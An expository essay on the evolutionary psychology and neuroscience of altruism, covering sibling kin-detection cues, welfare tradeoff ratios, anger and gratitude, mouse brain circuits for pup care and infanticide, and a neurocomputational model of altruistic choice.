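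The rule has the same form as the toy model. If a person weighted a relative's gain by *r*, she would help exactly when selection favoured helping. *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures* (Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues, 2016) describes what this implies within a family. Other things being equal, a man should value his own welfare twice as much as his full brother's and four times as much as that of a half-sister with the same mother. But their mother is equally related to all three, so selection favours mothers who encourage their children to value each other as much as themselves. He therefore can't rely on her for the right weights. Kinship terms aren't much more reliable, since "aunt" can mean a father's sister or an uncle's wife, so people need other evidence of who their relatives are.

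### Two cues to kinship

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) proposed in *The architecture of human kin detection* that people use two cues to recognise siblings. The first is seeing their mother care for a newborn, who among our ancestors was very probably her child. Only the older sibling can use this cue, because the younger one wasn't alive when the older one was a baby. The second is the number of years two children live together. Ancestral parents kept their children close, so siblings spent more time together than unrelated children did.

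In their model, a mechanism called the kinship estimator turns these cues into a number for each familiar person, the kinship index. The index influences two motives, willingness to help that person and sexual aversion to them. Kinship matters for sexual aversion as well as for helping because children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene.

Edward Westermarck suggested in 1891 that growing up together weakens later sexual attraction. Anthropologists found support for this idea in Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up in groups, and in Taiwanese families that adopted a girl as a future bride for their son. People raised together in these ways seldom married, or had fewer children and more divorces if they did. But marriage records provide little evidence about whether growing up together also makes people more generous to each other.

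Researchers can swap newborn ground squirrels between litters but can't do the same with people, so Lieberman and her colleagues surveyed more than 600 participants and compared their family histories with their feelings about particular siblings. They scored the maternal cue as present if the participant had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same biological mother. They didn't check whether the participant had seen maternal care, so the score records only the opportunity to see it. For the second cue, they counted the years the two had lived together before the participant turned 18.

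To measure altruism, the researchers asked 154 young people about 287 siblings. Participants reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and rated from 0 to 6 how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. Other participants reported how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling, either by rating it or by ranking it against other acts. Some also ranked how wrong they considered 19 acts, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister they didn't know. Nearly all the women gave the highest disgust ratings, so the researchers analysed only the men's ratings.

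The table shows how strongly years of living together correlated with each measure. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Maternal cue absent | Maternal cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Favours and willingness to donate a kidney | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked against other acts | 0.33 | −0.10 |
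| Disgust, rated (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

Without the maternal cue, participants who had lived with a sibling for longer were more willing to help and more averse to incest. With the cue, willingness to help and aversion to incest were both high, regardless of how long the siblings had lived together. Judging by the trend lines, a younger sibling must live with an older one for about 14 to 18 years to reach the same level. A correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17 per cent of the variation in helping, so many other things affect it too.

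Older siblings can use both cues, so Lieberman and colleagues compared the two in that group. The maternal cue predicted altruism towards a younger sibling even after they adjusted for years together, though the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.22. When they adjusted for the maternal cue instead, the correlation between years together and altruism fell from 0.24 to 0.04.

The number of years siblings lived together didn't predict how generous participants considered themselves in general. This is evidence against the explanation that stable, affectionate families both keep children together for longer and make them kinder. Years together also predicted moral opposition to incest only if the sibling was of the opposite sex, which a general effect of family life wouldn't explain. That comparison is less secure, because only 30 people contributed to the same-sex result.

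### One estimate behind two motives

The researchers infer a single kinship index because the same cues affect both motives in the same pattern. They also reason that if each cue acted on the motives directly, the effects should add up. Instead, the maternal cue cancelled the effect of years together, as it would if a mechanism combined the cues first and used the better one when it was available.

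This shows that the cues interact, but separate estimators for each motive would produce the same correlations if they followed the same rule. The altruism and disgust results also came from different groups of participants, so the study couldn't test whether a person's two reactions to the same sibling vary together. Lieberman and Lobel later found both greater altruism and weaker sexual attraction between unrelated people who had grown up together in a kibbutz, which fits a shared estimate better than coincidence.

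Among participants with older siblings, beliefs about who their relatives were predicted helping even after adjustment for years lived together, while years together only marginally predicted helping after adjustment for beliefs. Years together still predicted all three measures of incest aversion after adjustment for beliefs, which had no effect of their own. Helping therefore seems to depend on something that doesn't affect aversion, perhaps a sense of what one owes to family. In small samples of people with older step- or adoptive siblings, years together predicted both helping (22 pairs) and men's disgust (16 pairs), although the participants knew that these siblings weren't blood relatives.

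If the model is right, the motive to help siblings and the aversion to incest share a specialised part, the kinship estimate, but could still be changed separately. Removing the estimate to prevent nepotism would also remove much of people's aversion to incest, whereas cutting only the connection from the estimate to helping would leave the aversion intact. The two motives already differ in their targets, since people help siblings of either sex but feel sexual aversion mainly towards those they might otherwise find attractive.

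### Later tests

Sznycer and colleagues tested the altruism half of the model in six samples, two from California and one each from Hawaii, Belgium, Argentina and a village on the Caribbean island of Dominica. Participants said how willing they would be to make sacrifices for a sibling, such as donating a kidney, lending $1,000 or, in Dominica, serving some of the sibling's jail sentence. Where the maternal cue was absent, the correlation between years together and altruism ranged from 0.35 to 0.63 in five samples. In Argentina it was only 0.19, which could be due to chance. No sample showed a reliable correlation where the cue was present.

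The replication across six samples is impressive, but slightly less broad than it looks. The first Californian sample has the same age range, average age and spread of ages as the 2007 altruism sample, so it may include the same students. Dominica has also had centuries of European influence, and Sznycer and his colleagues accept that shared culture could explain some of the agreement between countries. All the answers were self-reports, and people who offered a kidney on the questionnaire didn't have to donate one.

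Their data also show that people respond to cues rather than to relatedness. Hamilton's rule would give a half-sibling half the weight of a full sibling, but participants were about as altruistic towards younger half-siblings who shared their mother as towards younger full siblings. Nearly all participants had the maternal cue for both. They gave less help to younger half-siblings who shared only their father, and no more than they gave to step-siblings. Whether participants had lived with their father when a sibling was born made no detectable difference, although some of these comparisons included too few people to detect a modest effect.

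The evidence on sexual aversion is less consistent. In a Belgian experiment by Delphine De Smet and colleagues, sensors on women's faces recorded stronger signs of disgust at imagined sexual acts with an older brother the longer the two had lived together. But *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, a small study, found the expected effect only for years lived with a sibling of the same sex, not the opposite sex.

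Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, surveyed 1,863 adults with at least one sibling of the opposite sex, and 13 per cent reported past sexual contact with a sibling. Contact was less common among those who had lived in close proximity. This link disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but these included disgust and sexual interest in the sibling, through which proximity is supposed to reduce contact. The result for the maternal cue fits the theory less well, because the cue didn't predict contact even before adjustment, or among older siblings, the only ones who could have used it. However, much of the contact happened in childhood and about half was coercive, so its frequency is a poor measure of adult aversion.

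Researchers also disagree about timing. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, found that among men without the maternal cue, an age gap of less than about three years with a sister predicted stronger aversion, and concluded that early childhood matters most. In the 2007 study, total years together predicted altruism and two of the three measures of aversion better than the sibling's age when they began living together, while the starting age better predicted the third measure, ranked disgust. The present evidence doesn't establish that aversion depends on an early period and helping on total time. If they did differ in this way, one index could hardly control both.

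### The welfare tradeoff ratio

People also make sacrifices for friends and neighbours, so kinship can't be the only influence on how much they value someone's welfare. The weight in the toy model is the welfare tradeoff ratio, which is how much a person values another's benefit relative to an equal benefit to herself. Evolutionary psychologists estimate it from people's choices, and neuroscientists fit similar weighted sums to brain activity.

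Suppose Ruth would give up $30 so that a friend gets $75, but not so that the friend gets $50. She gives when the friend's gain multiplied by her ratio is more than $30, so her ratio is above 0.4 (30 ÷ 75) and below 0.6 (30 ÷ 50). Asking whether she would give up $30 for the friend to get $60 would show whether it is above or below 0.5. Researchers use a list of such choices and look for the point at which the person stops giving.

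A negative ratio means that a person counts the other's loss as a gain. Suppose Ruth would pay $10 to make the man who humiliated her lose $40, but not to make him lose $20. The $40 loss is worth more than $10 to her and the $20 loss is worth less than $10, so her ratio towards him is between −0.5 and −0.25.

A hostile choice, like a generous one, does not show what a person ultimately wants. Ruth might pay to hurt the man because she expects it to stop him from humiliating her again. Then she might actually place no weight on his welfare, and the calculated weight would be negative only because it left out her future benefit. Letting down his tyres in secret is better evidence of spite, because he can't learn to respect her if he doesn't know she did it.

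### Anger and gratitude

The toy model didn't explain why an insult lowered the weight by 0.6. Cosmides and Tooby, working with Aaron Sell, developed an account of anger as a way of recalibrating welfare tradeoff ratios. On this account, people become angry when someone's behaviour implies that he gives their welfare less weight than they expect. Anger is supposed to raise his ratio towards them by leading them to threaten to hurt him or stop cooperating with him.

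Suppose a colleague takes a shortcut that saves him ten minutes but makes Ruth work an extra hour. If he had given her time a weight above 10 ÷ 60, about 0.17, relative to his own, he wouldn't have taken it. Ruth thinks she deserves at least 0.5, so she is angry. If the shortcut had saved him fifty minutes, his choice would have shown only that the weight was below 0.83, so it could still have been 0.5 or more. She would have lost the same hour but had less reason for anger. The theory can also explain why "I didn't know you would have to stay late" can calm someone down. If he didn't know about her loss, his choice isn't evidence of how much weight he gives her time.

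Ruth may also lower her own ratio towards him until he treats her better. She might stop doing him favours, which requires only a ratio near zero. She might also accept a loss to make his life harder, which could mean that the ratio has become negative. As in the toy model, a negative ratio can produce spite without a separate mechanism.

Gratitude does the reverse. If the colleague spends 45 minutes to save Ruth an hour, he appears to give her time a weight above 0.75. That is more than she expected, so she raises her own ratio towards him, which makes her more likely to help him later.

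In 2009, Sell, Tooby and Cosmides reported that physically stronger men became angry more readily and more often resolved conflicts in their favour. The theory predicts this, because a stronger man can make more effective threats. But strong men may have learned that getting angry works, so the correlation does not show that anger evolved to change ratios.

### Are people consistent?

If Ruth consistently values a friend's welfare at half her own, a ratio of 0.5, she should give whenever the friend gains more than twice what Ruth loses, and refuse otherwise. Researchers can check this by finding the switching point between giving and refusing that best fits her answers, then counting how many answers agree with it. Andrew Delton and colleagues, who have used lists of such choices in industrial and small-scale societies, report that people's choices are highly consistent.

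How well a person's answers fit a switching point should be compared with chance, because even random answers fit fairly well once the researcher has picked the best point. If someone tossed a coin for each of ten choices, the best-fitting switching point would match about seven of them on average. Perfect agreement would be much more impressive, since coin tosses would produce it in only about one list in a hundred.

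Perfectly consistent choices show only that a person becomes less willing to give as giving the same benefit costs her more, not that her mind contains a single ratio. Suppose Ruth has one mechanism that motivates her to make her friend happy and another that motivates her to keep the money, and she acts on the stronger motive. She would also stop giving at one point on the list. So would someone who gives out of guilt, if she feels guilty about refusing only when giving would cost her little. A stronger test would be whether the same ratio appears with different kinds of benefit and different amounts at stake.

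Sznycer and colleagues' data provide a partial test of this kind. In California and Hawaii, willingness to lend money, give money, donate a kidney and interrupt one's life for a year to pay for a sibling's education all loaded on a single statistical factor. In Dominica, willingness to share earnings, nurse a sick sibling and serve jail time also loaded on a single factor. People seem to have an overall level of willingness to sacrifice for a given sibling. But several separate mechanisms, each responding to affection for the sibling, could produce the same pattern.

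The ratio may also depend on which other people are being considered. Sznycer and his colleagues cite Delton's suggestion that people weigh someone's welfare against that of third parties as well as their own. This might explain the weak result in Argentina, where participants answered questions about only one sibling. A participant may value a sister's welfare highly when considering her alone, but less when the next question is about a closer brother. If so, people compute at least part of the ratio when they make a choice, rather than recalling a stored number.

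### What is left to subtract

If Ruth's ratio towards her friend is 0.5, she will refuse to give up $30 for her friend to get $50, which looks selfish, but will give up $30 for her friend to get $75, which looks generous. Both choices come from the same ratio, so there is no separate selfish part of her to remove. Making her less selfish would have to mean raising the ratio or reducing the weight she gives to her own gains, and either would change her generous choices too.

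A mother whose ratio was 1 for everyone would be perfectly impartial and would value a stranger's child as much as her own. In *The Evolution of Moral Cognition*, Cosmides, Guzman and Tooby (2019) think that her children, who evolved to expect a mother's love, might fail to form lasting attachments, but they admit that no one knows.

Spite is easier to remove from this model than selfishness. A designer could prevent the ratio from falling below zero without changing any positive value. The agent would then never make a sacrifice just to hurt someone, and at the moment of choice it would be as kind to friends as before. So even if kindness and spite share a mechanism, restricting the mechanism's range may remove spite.

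The restriction's drawbacks would depend on what else the negative values do. Cosmides and colleagues cite evidence that cooperation in groups collapses if nobody punishes free riders, though two partners can sometimes cooperate without punishment if each is free to leave. If people punish free riders because their ratios towards them become negative, the restriction would remove that motive. They could still punish for the sake of others in the group, but only if they cared enough about those others to accept the burden of punishing. Someone who relied on anger to defend herself might also make less convincing threats.

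### Several systems behind the ratio

Cosmides and her colleagues extend their case for specialised programs to social behaviour. Friends have to return favours to keep a friendship going, but close relatives can keep receiving help without returning it. Sharing food widely makes more sense when success in hunting depends on luck than when it depends on effort. They therefore expect each kind of social situation to have a system with its own concepts, emotions and rules, rather than a single faculty governing all social behaviour.

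This is compatible with a common ratio if the systems all help to set it. Kin detection might raise Ruth's ratio towards her brother, a history of favours might raise it towards a friend, and anger might lower it towards a rude colleague. Each choice would then use one number, but a designer could remove one influence on it, such as anger, and leave the others, so Ruth would still favour her brother and her friend.

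Tooby, Cosmides and colleagues distinguish an intrinsic ratio, which applies even when the other person can't find out or retaliate, from a monitored ratio, which applies when they can. For example, a man might treat his boss generously only when the boss will find out. His intrinsic ratio is closer to what philosophers mean by concern for another's welfare, while his monitored ratio may reflect only his interest in keeping his job. Questionnaires that don't control for who will know the answers may mix the two.

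On a more radical version of the rival reading, the mind has no common ratio. One system governs how people treat kin, another governs how they treat trading partners, and the ratio is only a researcher's summary of the results. The two versions predict different effects of brain injury. An injury that lowered a common ratio would make a patient less kind to her brother, her friends and strangers, and perhaps more spiteful to her enemies. If the systems work separately, an injury could make her cold towards her brother without weakening her loyalty to her friends.

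## Brain circuits for caring for and killing young in mice

Injuries to the human brain rarely damage only one mechanism, so they seldom show clearly whether two motives are separate. In mice, researchers can switch one type of cell in one region on or off while the animal responds to a pup. The same mouse may care for pups at one stage of life and kill them at another, so researchers can look for the circuits behind both behaviours in one brain.

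Virgin male laboratory mice typically attack pups. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) tested males at different times after mating. Those tested within 12 days still attacked. By days 17 to 20, just before their own pups were due, none attacked and half cared for pups. By days 25 to 27, all of them did. Virgin females vary more. Many look after any pups they meet, but others ignore or kill them.

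### How to switch chosen cells on and off

Earlier researchers mostly destroyed small pieces of brain tissue and watched how behaviour changed. As Scientific American points out, this didn't show which types of cell mattered or how they were connected. Newer methods target cells that use a particular gene. Wu and colleagues chose the gene for galanin, a small protein that some neurons release as a signal. They bred mice in which the cells that make galanin also make an enzyme called Cre. Then they injected a modified virus into the medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus at the base of the brain. The virus carried a gene that stays inactive unless Cre is present, so the gene worked only in galanin-making cells near the injection.

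The effect depends on the extra gene. One gene makes a fragment of diphtheria toxin, which kills the cell. This is called ablation. Another makes a light-sensitive channel, so that the cell fires when blue light reaches it through an optical fibre in the brain. Other light-sensitive proteins silence the cell instead. Using light to control cells in this way is called optogenetics. Ablation is permanent, but an experimenter can turn the light on and off and compare the same mouse with and without it.

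Wu's team chose galanin because many of the neurons that parenting activates in the preoptic area make it. The team examined the brains of mice that had just been with pups, using traces of a gene called *c-fos* to identify recently active neurons. Between 33 and 44 per cent of the cells that parenting had activated made galanin, depending on whether the mice were fathers, virgin females or mothers. Mating activated mostly different cells. The cells active on two occasions overlapped by about 70 per cent when a male did the same thing both times, but by only 20 to 30 per cent when he mated once and cared for pups once.

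### What the galanin cells do

The toxin killed about 60 per cent of the galanin cells in the preoptic area. Three weeks after mating, only 2 of the 14 males that had lost more than half of these cells looked after pups, compared with 9 of 12 brothers. The brothers had the same injection but made no Cre, so the toxin gene stayed inactive. Most mothers with similar losses failed to carry pups back to the nest. When the researchers killed about 70 per cent of a different type of cell in the same area, the males' parenting didn't change, so the damage to parenting came from losing galanin cells in particular.

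Virgin females that lost more than half of their galanin cells also cared for pups less, and many attacked them. Mothers and fathers with the same losses neglected pups but never attacked them.

Activating the cells with light had the opposite effect. Six virgin males attacked pups in 18 of 19 trials without the light but in only 2 of 18 trials with it, when they also groomed the pups at length. Six animals is a small sample, and repeated trials on the same mouse aren't independent, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

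The manipulations also changed other behaviour. Males that had lost galanin cells were slower to mount females, and males whose galanin cells were stimulated with light fought other males less and moved around more. Stimulated fathers groomed pups more but crouched over them less. Only 17 to 27 per cent of galanin cells were active during parenting, so they probably include several types of cell with different functions.

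### The components of parenting

Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, sorted the galanin cells by the targets of their axons, the long fibres that carry their signals. Few cells sent axons to more than one of the targets the researchers compared, so the cells formed largely separate pools. The researchers could activate one pool at a time by placing the optical fibre over its target rather than over the cells.

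The researchers studied three targets this way. The periaqueductal grey, in the midbrain, helps produce instinctive movements. The ventral tegmental area, also in the midbrain, contributes to motivation and reward. The medial amygdala processes social smells. The researchers measured how much a mouse wanted to reach pups by putting a barrier in its cage that it had to climb.

| Axons stimulated | Pup grooming | Virgin males' attacks on pups | Climbing to reach pups | Fights between males |
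|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the periaqueductal grey | more | fewer | no change | no change |
| In the ventral tegmental area | no change | no change | more | no change |
| In the medial amygdala | no change | no change | no change | fewer |

The first two rows are a double dissociation of the kind Sternberg looks for, since one pool changed grooming but not climbing and the other changed climbing but not grooming. Silencing the pools in virgin females had matching effects, reducing grooming in one case and climbing in the other. Each group had only about ten mice, so some of the "no change" entries may hide small effects.

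Virgin males whose tegmental pool was active, however, climbed the barrier more often and then attacked the pups they reached. A stronger drive to reach a pup could therefore lead to killing as well as care, so these components don't correspond to kindness and cruelty. Kohl and colleagues note that this pool is normally active only during parenting. But a designer who copied only this pool, believing it to be the motive to care, would copy an eagerness to approach infants that another circuit has to make safe.

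### The cells that drive killing

In 2023 Long Mei, Dayu Lin and colleagues reported a search for the brain region behind infanticide in female mice. According to NYU Langone Health, where they work, they traced the regions connected to the preoptic area and stimulated seven of them to see which would make a mouse attack pups. The best candidate was the principal nucleus of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST), a small structure closely connected to the amygdala and hypothalamus. Blocking it chemically prevented infanticide almost every time. When the researchers activated it with light, both mothers and females without young killed pups in nearly all trials, starting within a second, but they rarely attacked other adults. *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis* reports that mothers went back to normal care once the light was off.

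The team also activated each region in brain slices while recording from the other, and found that activity in the care-promoting cells suppresses the cells that promote killing, and vice versa. Jamieson and Kohl (2026), in *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, describe this mutual suppression as a switch. Later work found the same arrangement in males.

Some invented numbers show how such a switch behaves. Suppose that each group of cells has an activity equal to its input minus the other group's activity, and that activity can't fall below zero. In a virgin female, the care cells receive an input of 6 and the killing cells 8. The killing cells settle at 8 and the care cells at 0, so she attacks. If motherhood raises the care cells' input to 10, they settle at 10 and the killing cells at 0, even though the killing cells' input is still 8. If all her care cells were then destroyed,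 the killing cells would return to 8 and she would attack again.

The mothers and fathers in Wu's study didn't resume attacking pups when they lost galanin cells. Either parenthood also reduces the input to the cells that drive killing, as Wu and colleagues suppose, or enough care cells survived to inhibit them. The killing circuit survives parenthood, since Mei's team could activate it in mothers. In fathers, stimulating a pathway from another region near the amygdala to the preoptic area also increases infanticide, according to *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals*.

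In the toy model, a single weight produced both kindness and spite, but mice have separate groups of cells for caring for young and for killing them. An experimenter can silence one group while the other keeps working. This is much stronger evidence than any pattern of behaviour that the unwanted motive has machinery of its own, which is the first condition for removing it safely. Yet the two groups suppress each other, so whether a mouse cares for young or kills them depends mainly on the difference between the groups' inputs. One number could therefore summarise the behaviour quite well.

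The second condition, that wanted behaviour doesn't depend on the same cells, is more doubtful. The BNST cells that drive the killing of young carry a receptor for the hormone oestrogen, and silencing BNST cells with this receptor in males suppresses mating as well as fighting. Different cells within this type may control killing, mating and fighting, but it wouldn't be safe to assume this before deleting them.

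A third group of neurons, elsewhere in the hypothalamus, seems more specialised. *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression* (Anita Autry and colleagues, 2021) reports that these neurons are active during attacks on infants but not during other kinds of aggression. Inhibiting them in virgin males suppressed attacks on pups, and activating them in virgin females disrupted parenting.

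None of these cells is an obvious source of spite. Killing another female's pups may have evolved because it saves scarce food for the killer's own future young. That benefit would be selfish in the biological sense, but we couldn't infer from it whether the mouse wants the pup to suffer, wants it gone, or has no desire we would recognise.

### Mice that grow up without the trigger

The third condition is that the wanted motive can develop without the mechanisms behind the unwanted one. Silencing cells in an adult doesn't test this, but Wu and colleagues have some evidence from mice born without a working *Trpc2* gene. These mice have impaired signalling from the vomeronasal organ, a structure in the nose that detects chemical signals from other animals and normally triggers virgin males' attacks on pups.

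Virgin males without the gene attacked pups much less, and a large fraction of them retrieved pups, built nests and crouched over them as fathers do. These males were somewhat less attentive than females with the same mutation. Still, a male brain can develop the capacity for care even if the usual trigger for killing has never worked properly. The mutation removed the signal that provokes attacks on pups, but the organ that sends this signal also guides sexual behaviour. Males without the gene mount other males as well as females, apparently because they can't tell the sexes apart, and females without it court and mount as males do.

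The mutation presumably left the cells that drive killing in place but removed one of their main inputs. Stress or hunger might still activate them. Jamieson and Kohl also report that signals from the vomeronasal organ help the preoptic area mature, so the organ and the care circuit don't develop separately, even though care can appear without those signals.

### What decides which circuit wins

A mouse's treatment of pups depends heavily on its hormones. During pregnancy, oestradiol makes galanin cells more excitable and progesterone helps them form new connections. If researchers delete the receptor for either hormone from these cells, the usual increase in care during pregnancy doesn't happen. Neurons that release serotonin also affect how mice treat pups. In *Concerted actions of distinct serotonin neurons orchestrate female pup care behavior*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues found that those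 with axons in the preoptic area promote care in mothers, while those with axons in the BNST suppress contact with pups in virgin females.

Food deprivation can inhibit preoptic neurons in virgin female mice and lead them to neglect or attack pups. Stress has similar effects. An injection of a stress hormone into the brains of virgin female rats stopped them from retrieving and grooming pups, and larger doses caused infanticide.

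Experience with pups can prevent later attacks on them. Virgin females that have already spent time with pups don't attack them when hungry, and rats with earlier experience of pups don't kill them after receiving a stress hormone. Repeated contact can also turn an indifferent or aggressive adult into a reliable carer, including females without ovaries or a pituitary gland. Jamieson and Kohl therefore treat the parental system as a shared base that hormones and experience adjust, rather than as a fixed program for each kind of parent.

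Their review also reports that in male mice, weak stimulation of one type of inhibitory neuron in the medial amygdala promotes pup grooming, while stronger stimulation of the same type can trigger infanticide. This result fits badly with labelling cells as good or bad, because the behaviour depends on how active the cells are, much as it depended on the size of the weight in the toy model. Removing these cells to prevent the killing would also remove a source of care.

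### Mothers that attack intruders

A mother mouse will attack an unfamiliar adult that comes near her nest. This maternal aggression is part of caring for pups, and it matters for proposals that take mothers as a model, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's call for "maternal instincts" in AI.

Several findings suggest that care and maternal aggression can vary independently. *Wired for motherhood* reports that virgin females can learn to care for pups without becoming aggressive to intruders. *Reproductive function and behaviors* describes an experiment in which lowering the amount of an oestrogen receptor in the preoptic area reduced the time females spent licking and nursing pups but did not change their aggression. Maternal aggression also has a partly separate circuit, which runs from the posterior amygdala to the ventromedial hypothalamus.

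Motherhood activates part of this circuit. *Activation of “silent” nerve cells explains aggressiveness in mouse mothers*, a press release on AlphaGalileo, describes neurons that control aggression in males and are inactive in females that aren't pregnant. Jamieson and Kohl explain that prolactin and oxytocin, hormones that also support milk production and care, make these neurons more excitable in mothers. When the neurons drive an attack, the mother interrupts retrieving or nursing her pups.

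Care and aggression use different cells at some points and share influences at others. *Wired for motherhood* lists the lateral septum and the preoptic area, together with the neighbouring part of the BNST, as regions involved in both. A pathway from the prefrontal cortex to the preoptic area is more active when mothers defend pups than when they care for them. When a threat appears, mothers tend to run to an exposed pup and carry it to safety, and this pathway seems to drive the rescue.

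Virgin female mice can care for pups without defending a nest, but it is less clear that a mother could keep her full defensive response after losing interest in pups. Removing only a mother mouse's aggression looks feasible if the intervention targets the cells that drive it rather than the hormones that prepare her for both aggression and care. But she would then not fight off an intruder that might kill her litter.

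### What a mouse wants

Sober and Wilson asked whether natural selection would give parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare or only a desire for pleasure and relief. Experiments on rodents reveal a good deal about the brain circuits behind parental behavior, but they don't answer this question, because a mouse that retrieves a pup may want the pup to be safe, or may want pleasure or relief for itself.

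One possibility is that a female retrieves pups to stop an unpleasant noise, as an observer motivated mainly by personal distress might help Elaine. Pups that are cold or lost make ultrasonic distress calls, which activate neurons in the female's lateral habenula that encode unpleasant feelings. These neurons are active while she retrieves pups, and damage to the habenula disrupts retrieval. Some cells in the rat brain respond both to the animal's own pain and to another rat's.

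Part of rodent care also seems to come from learning by reward, the mechanism that Piccinini and Schulz regard as one possible source of altruistic desires. Mother rats will press a lever to get access to pups, sometimes more often than they press it for cocaine. In virgin female mice that are learning to retrieve pups, dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area are most active during contact with a pup, and this activity declines as the females improve. When researchers briefly inhibited the neurons during contact, the females were worse at retrieving pups later. The same neurons help animals learn about many other rewards, so a designer who removed a general appetite for reward couldn't expect this route to care to survive.

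Some care may involve no desire at all. When Kohl stimulated the pool of galanin cells that ends in the periaqueductal grey, mice groomed pups but were no more willing to climb a barrier to reach them. This looks more like triggering an action than creating a wish for the pups' welfare. But Jamieson and Kohl suggest that galanin cells as a whole may represent an emotional state that favours caring actions in general. Such a state would be closer to a motive, though the motive could still be to feel better.

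Batson could distinguish some of these possibilities in people by offering them an escape and seeing who stayed to help. An experimenter could let a mouse get away from the sound of the pup, but couldn't easily find out whether the mouse expected to forget about the pup or had any idea of the pup's welfare.

### From pups to other adults

The preoptic area would matter more for altruism if it also helped animals to care for adults. Jamieson and Kohl cite recent work in mice showing that the neurons associated with parenting partly overlap with those associated with helping other adults. They take this as support for an old hypothesis that helping in general builds on systems that evolved for parental care. The overlap also makes them doubt that each social behaviour has its own circuit. A behaviour may instead depend on which shared cells are active together. *Parenting*, a 2020 review, reports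 that every brain region that lesion and drug studies have linked to parenting is also critical for other behaviours.

The psychologist Stephanie Preston has developed the hypothesis into a theory of human altruism. She proposes that the urge to help a stranger in need comes from brain mechanisms that originally made parents respond to helpless offspring. Tom is eighty and unrelated to Ruth, but he is frail and can't get to hospital by himself, which might be enough to activate these mechanisms in her. Preston proposes that humans, like rodents, have opposing systems for avoidance and approach. In her theory, avoidance depends on regions including the amygdala, the periaqueductal grey and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which is on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Approach depends on the ventral tegmental area and the regions it supplies with dopamine.

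FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues (2015) tested this theory in a brain scanner in *Empathic concern drives costly altruism*. Participants started with £20 and made 20 decisions about how much to keep, up to £1 each time. The more they kept, the stronger the electric shock to another person they had met beforehand. After each decision, they watched a video of that person's reaction. The other person was working with the experimenters and the videos were prerecorded, but the 17 participants in the analysis appeared to believe the set-up. On average, they kept £12.71 of the £20. A random multiplier could turn the money they had left into as much as £200.

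People who scored higher on a questionnaire about empathic concern gave up more money (a correlation of 0.53). Their concern was associated with activity in the ventral tegmental area, the caudate and the subgenual anterior cingulate, all of which Preston's theory connects with caregiving. A general tendency towards personal distress had a correlation of only 0.16 with giving. This fits both Preston's theory and Batson's distinction between empathic concern and personal distress.

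However, the study had only 17 participants, so a correlation of 0.53 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.80, and it isn't reliably larger than 0.16. The more distress participants reported after one video, the weaker the shock they chose next, so they may have been sparing themselves as well as the other person. The ventral tegmental area also responds to many rewards, so the activity scanned there while someone spares a stranger could equally come from a system for caring for infants or a general system for valuing things.

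The mouse experiments also fit poorly with the theory's division between approach and avoidance regions. The theory counts the periaqueductal grey as an avoidance region, yet in Kohl's mice the galanin cells that reach it promote grooming and prevent attacks. The region contains different pathways for different actions, and another of its inputs promotes attacks on pups. These pathways would be hard to distinguish in a human brain scan, which averages over very large numbers of neurons.

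If the caregiving system starts working in childhood, the theory could explain some of the help that toddlers give adults, even though toddlers are years away from being able to have offspring. A recent preprint reports that mice begin to care for younger pups abruptly between 14 and 15 days after birth, well before sexual maturity and without earlier social experience. Young animals also help to rear infants in many species that breed cooperatively, including humans.

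A harder problem is that a shared evolutionary origin doesn't imply shared mechanisms today. Bats' wings and human hands both evolved from the forelimbs of a common ancestor, but studying an injured hand would teach us little about how bats fly. Lin cautions that nobody yet knows whether the BNST and the preoptic area do the same jobs in people as in mice. Preston's theory would have far stronger support if damage to one system in the human brain weakened both care for infants and help for strangers, without reducing people's ability to pursue rewards for themselves.

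## Brain recordings of people and monkeys choosing for self and others

Mice use different cells to care for pups and to kill them, but a person deciding whether to give money away has to compare her own payoff with someone else's. There are two main accounts of how the brain does this. In one, a single valuation process adds up what each person stands to gain, as in the toy model. In the other, a selfish system and an altruistic system favour different options, and the stronger one wins. Both accounts predict that people will stop giving once it costs them too much, so choices alone can't show which is right. Researchers have therefore also measured decision times and brain activity.

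### A model of one choice

Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, describe a single valuation process in enough detail to test it. They scanned 51 men while each made 180 decisions about real money. Each time, a man chose whether to accept a proposed pair of payments, one for himself and one for a volunteer in another room. If he declined, both would get $50. Every proposal gave one of them more than $50 and the other less. On average, the men chose generously 21 per cent of the time, but some never did, and the most generous did so 61 per cent of the time.

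In the model, the brain repeatedly estimates how much better the proposal is than $50 each and adds every estimate to a running total, *E*:

*E*(new) = *E*(old) + *s* × (own payment − 50) + *o* × (partner's payment − 50) + noise

*s* is the weight on the man's own money and *o* the weight on his partner's. The noise is a random amount that differs each time. The total starts at zero. If it reaches an upper threshold, the man accepts the proposal, and if it reaches a lower one, he refuses. The thresholds can move towards zero as time passes, so even a close decision ends.

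Suppose, for example, that *s* is 0.6 and *o* is 0.1, and that a proposal would give the man $40 and his partner $100. He would lose $10 and his partner would gain $50, so each round contributes −6 + 5 = −1 before noise, and by his own values he should refuse. Suppose also that the noise is a coin toss that adds 3 for heads and subtracts 3 for tails, so that each round moves the total up by 2 or down by 4. If the thresholds stay at 6 and −6, three heads in a row make him accept and two tails in a row make him refuse. Overall, he accepts 20 per cent of the time.

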